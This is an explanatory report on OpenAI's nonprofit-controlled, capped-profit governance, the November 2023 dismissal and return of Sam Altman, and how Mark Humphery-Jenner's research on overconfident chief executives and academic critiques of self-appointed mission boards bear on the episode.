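# Mark Humphery-Jenner and the governance of OpenAI's nonprofit-controlled, capped-profit structure

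## How did OpenAI's nonprofit control a company with investors, and what happened in November 2023?

Mark Humphery-Jenner is an associate professor of finance at UNSW Business School in Sydney. His Switzer author profile, *Mark Humphery-Jenner*, lists his main research interests as corporate governance and law and finance. Scholars in that field study how investors keep some control over the people who run a company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took billions of dollars from investors while giving them almost no formal control.

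### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance digital intelligence in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, committed $1 billion together with other backers, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the first few years.

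By OpenAI's own account, which The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* repeats with some caution, only about $130 million of the $1 billion ever arrived. Meanwhile, OpenAI's costs, modest at first, were rising. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and its researchers had found that the systems using the most computing power produced the most impressive results. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. A charity can ask for gifts, but it has no shares to sell, so it can't offer investors part of any future profits.

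In March 2019, OpenAI created a subsidiary named OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, a form of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the proceeds. The general partner was the original charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the "nonprofit parent" below), and the limited partners were the investors and employees. OpenAI coined the term "capped-profit" for the new company because the limited partners' returns had a fixed ceiling, with everything above it going to the nonprofit parent. Most of the staff, about 100 people at the time, worked for the subsidiary from then on.

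The chain of legal entities later grew longer. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes it as of September 2025. The nonprofit parent owned and controlled a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and held the majority of OpenAI Global, LLC, by then the capped-profit company. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. The same board sat at the top, so a reader can ignore the middle layers for most purposes.

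### What the board could do, and what investors could not

In finance, control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors and to make the decisions that no contract settles in advance, and cash-flow rights are a claim on the profits. Shareholders in an ordinary company have both. They want control largely to protect their claim on the profits from the agency problem, which is that people who run an organisation may serve their own aims instead of those of the people they act for. OpenAI's investors had cash-flow rights, up to the cap, but the nonprofit's board held the control rights.

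According to The Economist, bylaws from January 2016 allowed a majority of the nonprofit's directors to add or remove directors. No shareholder or outside member elected them, so the board chose its own successors. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

The directors had a fiduciary duty to the mission, meaning they were legally required to act in its interest. The company's primary duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, and every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. According to The Economist, the company could also reinvest all of its profits until it achieved AGI, so investors might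 wait indefinitely for a payout without the company breaching the contract.

OpenAI also limited the directors' financial interests. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) describes a stricter rule, under which no director could hold a financial interest. OpenAI said that same month only that its *independent* directors held no equity, which fits the 2019 rule better. Under either version, most of the directors who could dismiss the chief executive would not gain or lose money by doing so.

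Microsoft was by far the largest outside backer. It pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 restructuring, partly in cloud computing, and had invested $13 billion since then, according to a Reuters report carried by China Daily (2026). Neither Microsoft nor the venture capital firms had a board seat. Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Sequoia and a16z had bought their shares through tender offers, which are offers to buy stock from existing holders. Mathews found no sign in the investment documents of a "key man" clause, the usual term that protects investors if a named leader leaves. Microsoft did have an operating relationship with OpenAI, which trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres and depended on them entirely.

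### The profit cap

The cap is simple enough to write down. For an investor who puts in an amount *I* under a cap multiple *m*, and whose share of the profits would be *S* if there were no cap:

investor receives = the smaller of *S* and *m* × *I*

nonprofit receives = whatever remains of *S*

For the first round of investors, *m* was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, the example TechCrunch gave when OpenAI announced the plan. If this investor's uncapped share came to $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit parent would receive the other $500 million. If the uncapped share were $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, and some observers in 2019 doubted that such a high cap would make OpenAI much different from any other start-up.

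The multiple of 100 did not apply to every investor, though people often describe the cap that way. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds as the risk fell. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. At an illustrative multiple of 9, the same $10 million could earn no more than $90 million, and $1.41 billion of that $1.5 billion would go to the nonprofit.

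The Economist wrote in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year starting in 2025, as the technology news site The Information had also reported. According to the forum post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change, so the claim rests on press reports. If those reports are right, after three increases the first-round investor in the example would have a ceiling of at least $1.6 billion, and the nonprofit would get none of its $500 million. The plan had little time to matter, because in October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes all of the corporation's equity as ordinary stock with no cap.

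### 17 to 21 November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent members made up four of the six, enough under the bylaws for the board to act.

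On Friday 17 November those four dismissed Altman and removed both him and Brockman from the board, though they meant Brockman to keep his job. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason in its announcement: after a deliberate review, the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision a few minutes before Altman did. Brockman and several researchers resigned in protest.

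By Sunday, Altman and Brockman were back at the San Francisco headquarters to negotiate. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Murati and other executives were pressing the board to reinstate both men and then resign, and that the directors' future had become a sticking point. Investors were privately seeking the same outcome. The board refused, and that night it replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. He was the third person to hold the top job in three days. Microsoft promised on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them into a new research subsidiary.

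That offer gave the staff somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision. About 500 people had signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati publicly sided with the employees. So did Sutskever, who apologised for his part in the dismissal and signed the letter, but did not say whether he would leave the board himself.

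D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks said they were ready to test whether the staff would really quit. Venture investors were looking into legal action, and one told reporters that a suit could come the next day but didn't specify what kind. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to step down. Customers began approaching rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV. Nadella declined on television to predict who would be running OpenAI on Tuesday morning, but promised to back Altman whether he returned to his old job or joined Microsoft.

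The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman on Tuesday 21 November. The formal handover came about a week later, when OpenAI published messages from Altman and the new chairman, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. The other two members of Taylor's first board were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Microsoft gained a place as a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not rejoin the board, at least at first. Altman told the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

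### The outside review

The new board promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. It kept the report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes, and released a summary. The public account of the findings therefore comes from a committee of the board that took over when Altman came back, which is a reason to read it with some care.

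The findings, as OpenAI summarised them, don't fully vindicate either side. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and partners. This contradicted a common guess at the time, which The Economist had aired, that the directors thought Altman was rushing out products with too little concern for safety.

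The lawyers were more critical of the directors' procedure. The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the main stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. It had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith. After the review, Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors from outside the company were added.

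Altman's candour came up again in sworn testimony in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) recounts a video deposition in which Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that this was not true. Her testimony lends some weight to the board's complaint, but it concerns what Altman told a colleague and doesn't show what he told the directors. Musk's lawyers used it, together with testimony from Sutskever and Toner, to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according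 to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

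## What has Mark Humphery-Jenner argued about boards, chief executives and OpenAI?

Searches found no articles, interviews or talks by Humphery-Jenner on OpenAI. UNSW's *Select Publications* lists dozens of his opinion pieces and videos from 2023 to early 2026, and no title mentions OpenAI. Many are about Australian tax, public spending, universities and the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. UNSW's business magazine published an article on Altman's dismissal, *Who is OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, but Toby Walsh, also of UNSW, wrote it. According to UNSW, Humphery-Jenner had a paper, "Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents", at a finance conference in Hobart the week OpenAI rehired Altman.

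Much of his academic work is about the related question of how a chief executive's temperament affects a company and whether a board can do anything about it. He trained in finance and law, and UNSW's *Associate Professor Mark Humphery-Jenner* lists three doctorates and a law degree. He has worked in investment banking and consulted for hedge funds. Some of his early papers are about takeovers and entrenched managers (those whom shareholders find hard to remove). The later ones are mostly about overconfidence.

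### Overconfidence and shareholder lawsuits

In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) tested whether shareholders are more likely to sue a company when its chief executive is overconfident. A securities class action is a suit that shareholders bring as a group after a company misleads them and they lose money. Under Rule 10b-5, the American rule the study covers, shareholders have to show that the company intentionally or recklessly, rather than just negligently, made a false statement or hid bad news.

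An overconfident executive could cross that line without meaning to cheat anyone. Executives who overrate a project tend to oversell it in public. They also tend to invest too much and to put off recognising the losses when the investments go badly. They may keep quiet about a bad quarter because they expect the next one to make up for it. In BusinessThink's *How overconfident CEOs could take down the firm* (2015), Humphery-Jenner traced the worry about such executives to scandals such as Enron's in 2001.

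The sample consists of large listed American companies from 1996 to 2012. It includes 1,375 lawsuits and more than 22,000 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Nobody can look inside a chief executive's head, so the study infers overconfidence from what executives do with their stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. Once the option has vested, meaning that the holder is free to use it, its value per share relative to that price is:

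confidence = (share price − exercise price) ÷ exercise price

Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at $30 and the market price is $51. Her profit would be $21 a share, so the ratio of profit to purchase price is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. A cautious person would take the profit and invest it elsewhere, since her salary and reputation already depend on the company. If she holds on, she probably expects the price to keep rising. The study classifies a chief executive as overconfident if this ratio, averaged over all her vested options, reaches 0.67 in at least two years. The label applies from the first of those years.

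The ratio rises whenever the share price does, so the measure may partly pick out chief executives of successful companies. Worse, an executive who inflated the share price by lying would also look more confident. To address this, Banerjee and colleagues removed the part of the measure that stock returns explain, and tried two other measures. One classed chief executives as overconfident if they bought their own company's stock and then did worse than the market over the next 180 days. The other counted newspaper articles that described them as confident or optimistic. The main result held each time.

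That is only partly reassuring, because the correlation between the option measure and the stock-purchase measure is just 0.002, which makes an executive's score on one practically useless for predicting the score on the other. The researchers think the two measures capture different aspects of behaviour. They may be right, but one of the measures could also mostly capture something other than overconfidence.

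### A third more likely to face a suit

Companies whose chief executives were not overconfident had a 4.5% chance of a class action in a given year. Overconfidence added 1.54 percentage points to the risk at otherwise similar companies. That is an increase of about a third, which the published paper reports as 33%, or roughly three extra lawsuits a year for every 200 companies.

The unadjusted gap was much wider. Overconfident chief executives ran about half of the companies, but those companies faced around 65% of the lawsuits, nearly twice the rate of the others. Much of that gap disappeared after Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for industry, company size, past stock returns and other features that attract lawsuits. Overconfidence among the other senior executives raised the risk further, but it made no clear difference among junior executives.

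The researchers found no significant difference in how often suits succeeded against companies with confident chief executives and against other companies, and the main result held when they excluded unsuccessful suits. If confident chief executives were sued more only because they talk more and give lawyers more to work with, more of the suits against their companies should have failed.

It is harder to establish that overconfidence leads to lawsuits, because overconfident people may be more willing to run companies that were already likely to face them. The researchers respond that companies tend to avoid such people after a suit, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies, and found similar results. This test shrank the sample from about 20,000 observations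 to 5,000, because many of the companies had never faced a suit.

### What more independent boards changed

The study's most useful evidence about boards comes from a change in the law. After Enron and other scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the stock exchanges tightened their listing rules around the same time. The new rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to keep executives off the committees that check the accounts and nominate directors. Chief executives also had to sign off on the accounts personally.

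The reform forced board changes only at companies that did not already meet its requirements in 2000. If independent directors restrain overconfident chief executives, the reform should have weakened the link between overconfidence and lawsuits mainly at those companies, and it did. Overconfidence added 2.4 percentage points to their yearly risk of a lawsuit before the reform and 0.3 points afterwards. The average risk was about 6%. Companies that already complied showed no significant change.

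This is better evidence than a plain comparison of companies with strong and weak boards, because well-run companies may choose both good directors and careful executives. The personal sign-off on the accounts applied to everyone, so it can't easily explain why only one group improved. But the reform brought several board changes at once, and the study can't separate their effects.

In an earlier working paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014) studied the same reform and found that overconfident chief executives afterwards invested less, took less risk and paid higher dividends. Their acquisitions also turned out better, and their companies' operating performance and market value improved, which suggests that the fall in lawsuits was not simply a result of executives becoming timid. The idea is that some overconfidence can be good for shareholders,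 provided that someone is in a position to check it.

### After a lawsuit, and at the next appointment

A lawsuit also seems to curb chief executives' overconfidence. Overconfidence predicted a first class action among companies that had never faced one, but no longer predicted another among those that had. The pattern held when Banerjee and colleagues looked only at chief executives who stayed for at least two, three or four years after the first suit, so firings don't fully explain it. Chief executives also scored lower on the option measure after a first suit. Because a fall in the share price would automatically lower the score, the researchers repeated the test on companies whose shares had not fallen.

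Fewer than 200 observations involve a company that shareholders sued more than once, so a real effect could easily go undetected. The lack of a predictive relationship for second lawsuits may partly reflect this small sample.

Boards also seemed to learn from class actions. Only about 30% of the chief executives whom companies hired after one were overconfident. The paper compares this with 67% for the whole sample, but elsewhere it puts the overall share at about half, which fits its other numbers better. If 67% of chief executives were overconfident, their 65% share of the lawsuits would not be disproportionate. A drop from about 50% to 30% is still large.

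Humphery-Jenner and three co-authors found in a working paper, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014), that overconfident senior executives were more likely than others to become chief executive. Mature, low-risk companies, which may be due for a change of strategy, tended to appoint them, and these companies gained in value and got more innovation for their money. A board that wants a company to change direction may therefore be looking for the same trait that makes a lawsuit more likely. The same four researchers also wrote *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, about the role of boards in such appointments.

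Humphery-Jenner also wrote about the lawsuit findings for general readers in The Conversation. He wrote that shareholders and boards can reduce the risk of class actions if they know which kinds of executives and directors tend to attract such suits.

### How far the findings carry over to OpenAI

Applying any of this to OpenAI is an inference from the papers, and nobody should take it for Humphery-Jenner's own view.

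The studies give no grounds for calling Altman overconfident. Their main measure needs several years of data on a chief executive's vested options, from a database that covers large listed companies, and OpenAI was not one of them in 2023. The lawsuit study doesn't fit his case either, because it concerns what companies tell investors, whereas the old board objected to what Altman told, or didn't tell, the directors. WilmerHale's review found that the board did not fire him over OpenAI's statements to investors.

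Lawsuits of this kind would also have been a poor check on OpenAI. Shareholders in a listed company usually don't have to prove that they personally relied on a false statement, because courts presume that the market price reflected it. OpenAI's investors had no public market price to support that presumption. The studies also judge success by lawsuits, dividends, profits and market value, which would not show whether a chief executive was serving humanity well. By those measures, a decision that advanced the mission at the investors' expense would count as a failure.

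The Sarbanes-Oxley result seems the most applicable to OpenAI, but its test of board independence is a poor guide to whether the board of November 2023 was willing to act. The study counted a board as independent enough if executives held fewer than half of the seats. OpenAI's board would have narrowly failed, since three of its six members worked for the company, yet it dismissed the chief executive, with one of those three voting to remove him.

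The researchers had a more routine kind of influence in mind, in which independent directors question a chief executive's plans and check the accounts before anything goes wrong. It seems plausible that this would help at a nonprofit-controlled company too. But the directors in these studies served companies with voting shareholders, so the data can't show whether independence helps when directors answer to no one.

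## Could the board be held to account, and could it serve both the mission and investors?

Only OpenAI's own directors and the state attorneys general had much power to hold the board to account. The directors chose and removed one another, and they owed their fiduciary duties to the charity's purpose. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, typically only another director or the attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching such duties.

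The attorneys general of Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, and California, where it operates, can insist that the charity stick to its stated purpose. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz explain in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that if directors want to use a charity's assets for something else, the attorney general takes part and a court must usually approve. The court first asks whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. But Roberto Tallarita argued in ProMarket (2024) that attorneys general's offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. They have the most leverage when a charity needs their consent. OpenAI needed it for its 2025 restructuring, but a board doesn't need it to dismiss a chief executive.

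Even a diligent attorney general would have been protecting OpenAI's mission, not its investors. Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) that venture capital firms in an ordinary start-up get board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. OpenAI's investors had no seats, and OpenAI had advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

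During the crisis, a lawyer for OpenAI made a different argument, which Helen Toner recalled a month later in an interview, Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. The lawyer said that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, and that it would be illegal for them not to resign at once. Toner answered that the nonprofit's mission came first. With respect to the investors, she seems to have been right, because they had all signed documents that said the same.

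Elon Musk, an early donor, later sued to enforce the mission. The court had to decide whether his exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and whether the two men had violated it, according to Fortune (2026). The jury decided neither question because it found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the case as a sign that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

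### Who stood to gain from growth

Most of the directors held control rights without cash-flow rights, so they could stop a profitable product launch without losing money themselves. But they would also lose no money if the company collapsed, and investors had to rely on the directors' judgement and goodwill.

The profit cap probably did little to align investors' motives with the mission, although OpenAI presented it as part of a structure that would do so. An investor below the cap keeps every extra dollar, just as an ordinary shareholder would, and a first-round investor has a financial motive to seek growth until returns reach 100 times the original stake.

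Even a lower cap would leave investors with roughly the usual incentives until OpenAI was worth far more. Suppose someone invested when the company was worth $29 billion, its valuation in 2023, with an illustrative cap of nine times the investment. Ignoring dilution, the stake would reach its cap when the company was worth about $261 billion. In February 2024 the valuation was $80 billion. The cap determined who would receive the very large profits above it, if there ever were any.

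The staff had similar reasons to want growth, because OpenAI paid them partly in profit interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders" because they have an investor's appetite for profit and the company can't function without them. OpenAI's employees had had few chances to cash out before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman during a sale of their shares. Outside investors then began to pull out and considered valuing the equity at zero. The sale eventually closed at the $80 billion valuation, which made a stake worth $1 million at the 2023 valuation worth about $2.8 million.

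The staff may have revolted for reasons other than money. In their letter, they accused the board of undermining the mission and of lacking the competence to oversee the company. Some may have trusted Altman more than four directors who wouldn't explain themselves. The signatures don't show which of these motives the staff had, and the Harvard chapter acknowledges that its account of the episode is partly speculation.

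### Why formal control was not enough

The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be more or less paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

Researchers with rare skills could have found other jobs anyway, but probably not all together and not by Monday morning. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone meant that each employee could threaten to leave at little risk, which made the threat believable to the board. Without needing a vote, Microsoft had left the directors with a choice between giving up control and controlling a company with hardly anyone in it.

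Fan and Nguyen conclude that the reversal also weakened future safety oversight, because it showed that business pressure could override the board. That seems right, although it assumes that the directors had been using their authority for safety, which Toner denies.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), make the most detailed case against boards like OpenAI's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They call the directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission.

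Fried and Reiter's argument starts from incentives. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay a director for it. If investors also have no vote, guardians get no reward for doing the job well and no penalty for doing it badly. Critics usually infer that guardians will do too little and give way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and their own mission. They call this "double trouble" and know of only one earlier example, at an ice-cream maker.

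When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board. Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors who elected their own successors. They could protect the company's social mission and brand integrity, even against Unilever, which chose the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. For two decades the two sides mostly kept their disagreements private. The directors say their objections kept open a Vermont factory that the chief executive proposed closing in 2008.

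In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to his sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and went ahead against Unilever's wishes. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. The directors' decision helped make the sales in the territories permanent, because the licensee sued and Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's there and in Israel for as long as he liked.

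They sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, and the new owner imposed term limits that disqualified three of the directors. The others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, but in the end Altman was still in charge and most of the directors were gone. Some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left, and Sutskever and Murati founded competing companies.

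### How much two cases can prove

Fried and Reiter mostly claim only that guardians can fail, and two cases are enough to show that. They say that guardians won't always fail, and that they don't know whether OpenAI's are good or bad for society. But two cases can't show how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its public crisis, and OpenAI's capped-profit company lasted more than four. Ordinary boards also dismiss founders, sometimes badly, and Fried and Reiter don't measure how often.

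The harm to investors is less clear than the phrase "double trouble" suggests. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the news report they cite for the fall gives rising commodity prices as the cause. At OpenAI, investors were in real danger of a loss, but it did not happen, and three months later investors were paying nearly three times the previous year's price. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

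The claim about OpenAI's mission depends partly on why the board acted. Fried and Reiter think it acted at least partly out of concern for safety. Toner says safety wasn't the reason, and WilmerHale reached the same conclusion in its review. Fried and Reiter reply that the damage followed regardless of the motive.

Safety work did suffer some damage after Altman's dismissal. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said management had not given his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, as Hetzner (2024) recounts in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. But Leike complained that safety had been losing out to products "over the past years", so at least part of the decline probably began before the dismissal. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated its safety researchers if the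 board had not dismissed Altman.

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. This is easy to believe for Ben & Jerry's, since few owners would choose that fight, but less obvious for OpenAI. Directors appointed by investors also need to be able to believe the chief executive, though they would surely have given Microsoft more than a few minutes' notice.

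Self-appointed control can also work well. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that nonprofit control, like shareholder control, can restrain self-serving managers, and that it can make a business more stable. Fried and Reiter discuss two long-lived examples, the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Hershey is controlled by a charitable trust that uses the income to run a school, and Novo Nordisk by a foundation that funds medical research, among other things. Both charities need their companies to make money, whereas OpenAI's might need its company to turn money down. The trouble therefore seems to come from combining unaccountable directors with a mission that competes with profit, and Hershey's success is little evidence of how that combination would work.

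### Drift towards profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws almost the opposite lesson from the same five days. Its title comes from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Even small shareholders who dislike pollution may take the money, because each knows that one vote won't decide the outcome. Managers who fear such a bid will increase pollution themselves to keep their jobs.

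OpenAI had closed off that route, because nobody could buy control of it. But it had given large profit interests to its staff and to Microsoft, and either could cripple the company by walking away. In the chapter's view, OpenAI had protected itself from shareholders, who posed little threat, but not from the people it depended on, and profit would eventually take priority whatever the board intended.

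The two accounts can be reconciled, because Fried and Reiter mainly describe what the board tried to do, while the Harvard chapter explains why it lost. Fried and Reiter themselves expect that, in the near future, OpenAI's directors are more likely to do too little than too much. The advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling the attorneys general that the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business since November 2023. The group was campaigning to dissolve the nonprofit, so this is an advocate's judgement, but it matches the outcome that the drift theory predicts.

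The chapter discusses some remedies but offers little hope that they would work. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety goals, but safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would control everyone's pay. Some dangers might also appear only long after the three years that such awards usually cover. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash and raise the money by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but few investors would want to buy them.

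### The case for the directors

The directors' main defence is that Altman did not keep them properly informed. Toner said in 2024 that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's caution than to OpenAI's. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. People familiar with the matter said the directors compared notes and concluded that he had misled one of them about another's opinion of Toner.

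If that is accurate, the board had a good reason to act, and that reason would apply at any company, whatever its mission. Outside directors know mostly what the chief executive tells them, so if they can't believe him, they can't check anything else. This is still one side's account, though Toner and Tasha McCauley both raised concerns about Altman's truthfulness as witnesses at the Musk trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

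Toner's most notorious remark was her reply to the lawyer's warning that the company might collapse: "That would actually be consistent with the mission." She later explained that she had taken the warning as intimidation, and had meant that humanity could benefit from AGI without OpenAI. The remark went down badly, but it follows from the founding documents. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, similarly argues that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. A board with that purpose must be able to refuse a profitable project, and in an extreme case to give up the company, so investors' losses alone can't show that the design failed. Fried and Reiter accept this, so they need the second half of their claim, that the guardians hurt the mission too.

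Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thought the board had chosen rightly. In *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional*, Skeet (2023) argued that a nonprofit's directors have cause to act if they feel the chief executive isn't fulfilling the mission, and that OpenAI had designed its board to take profit out of the decision. She wrote ten days after Altman's dismissal and acknowledged that nobody outside yet knew how he had been less than straightforward. Her argument therefore supports the board's authority to dismiss him better than it shows that the dismissal was correct.

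Skeet also criticized the directors. She wrote that Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper about the company she oversaw. She also pointed out that a nonprofit board must manage its assets prudently, and that OpenAI could do no research if most of its staff left. This partly supports the lawyer's point. The directors owed investors no loyalty, but directors who wrecked the company through carelessness could still have failed the mission.

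### What better directors could have fixed

Much of what went wrong in November 2023 was poor execution, and WilmerHale criticised the board for it. A board with the same powers could have investigated first, heard Altman out, told the staff what he had done and found an interim chief executive who would keep supporting it. The board had some reason for secrecy, since a warning would have given Altman time to rally support, but that doesn't explain why it still gave no examples once he was out.

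The choice of directors is harder to classify. Fan and Nguyen note that Adam D'Angelo was developing a chatbot platform that they regard as a competitor to OpenAI's products, though he has described the two as collaborators. They also note that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has links to Anthropic. These connections raise questions, but they don't show that anyone voted differently because of them. Other people could have filled the seats. But when directors pick their own successors, nobody outside the board is in a position to object.

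More skilful directors might have kept more of the staff on their side, perhaps enough to win, but they would still have faced employees with large profit interests and a supplier that could switch off the computers. Such a board could have served both the mission and the business as long as their needs matched. Once those needs diverged, the board's legal duty was clear, but it had no reliable way to carry it out. Toner and McCauley reached a similar view in The Economist in 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

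## What have OpenAI and Anthropic changed, and what can mission-driven AI firms learn?

In December 2024, thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit parent's control. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. The nonprofit would own shares in the new corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors reportedly wanted a simpler capital structure, and some had made their latest investments on the condition that OpenAI remove the profit cap.

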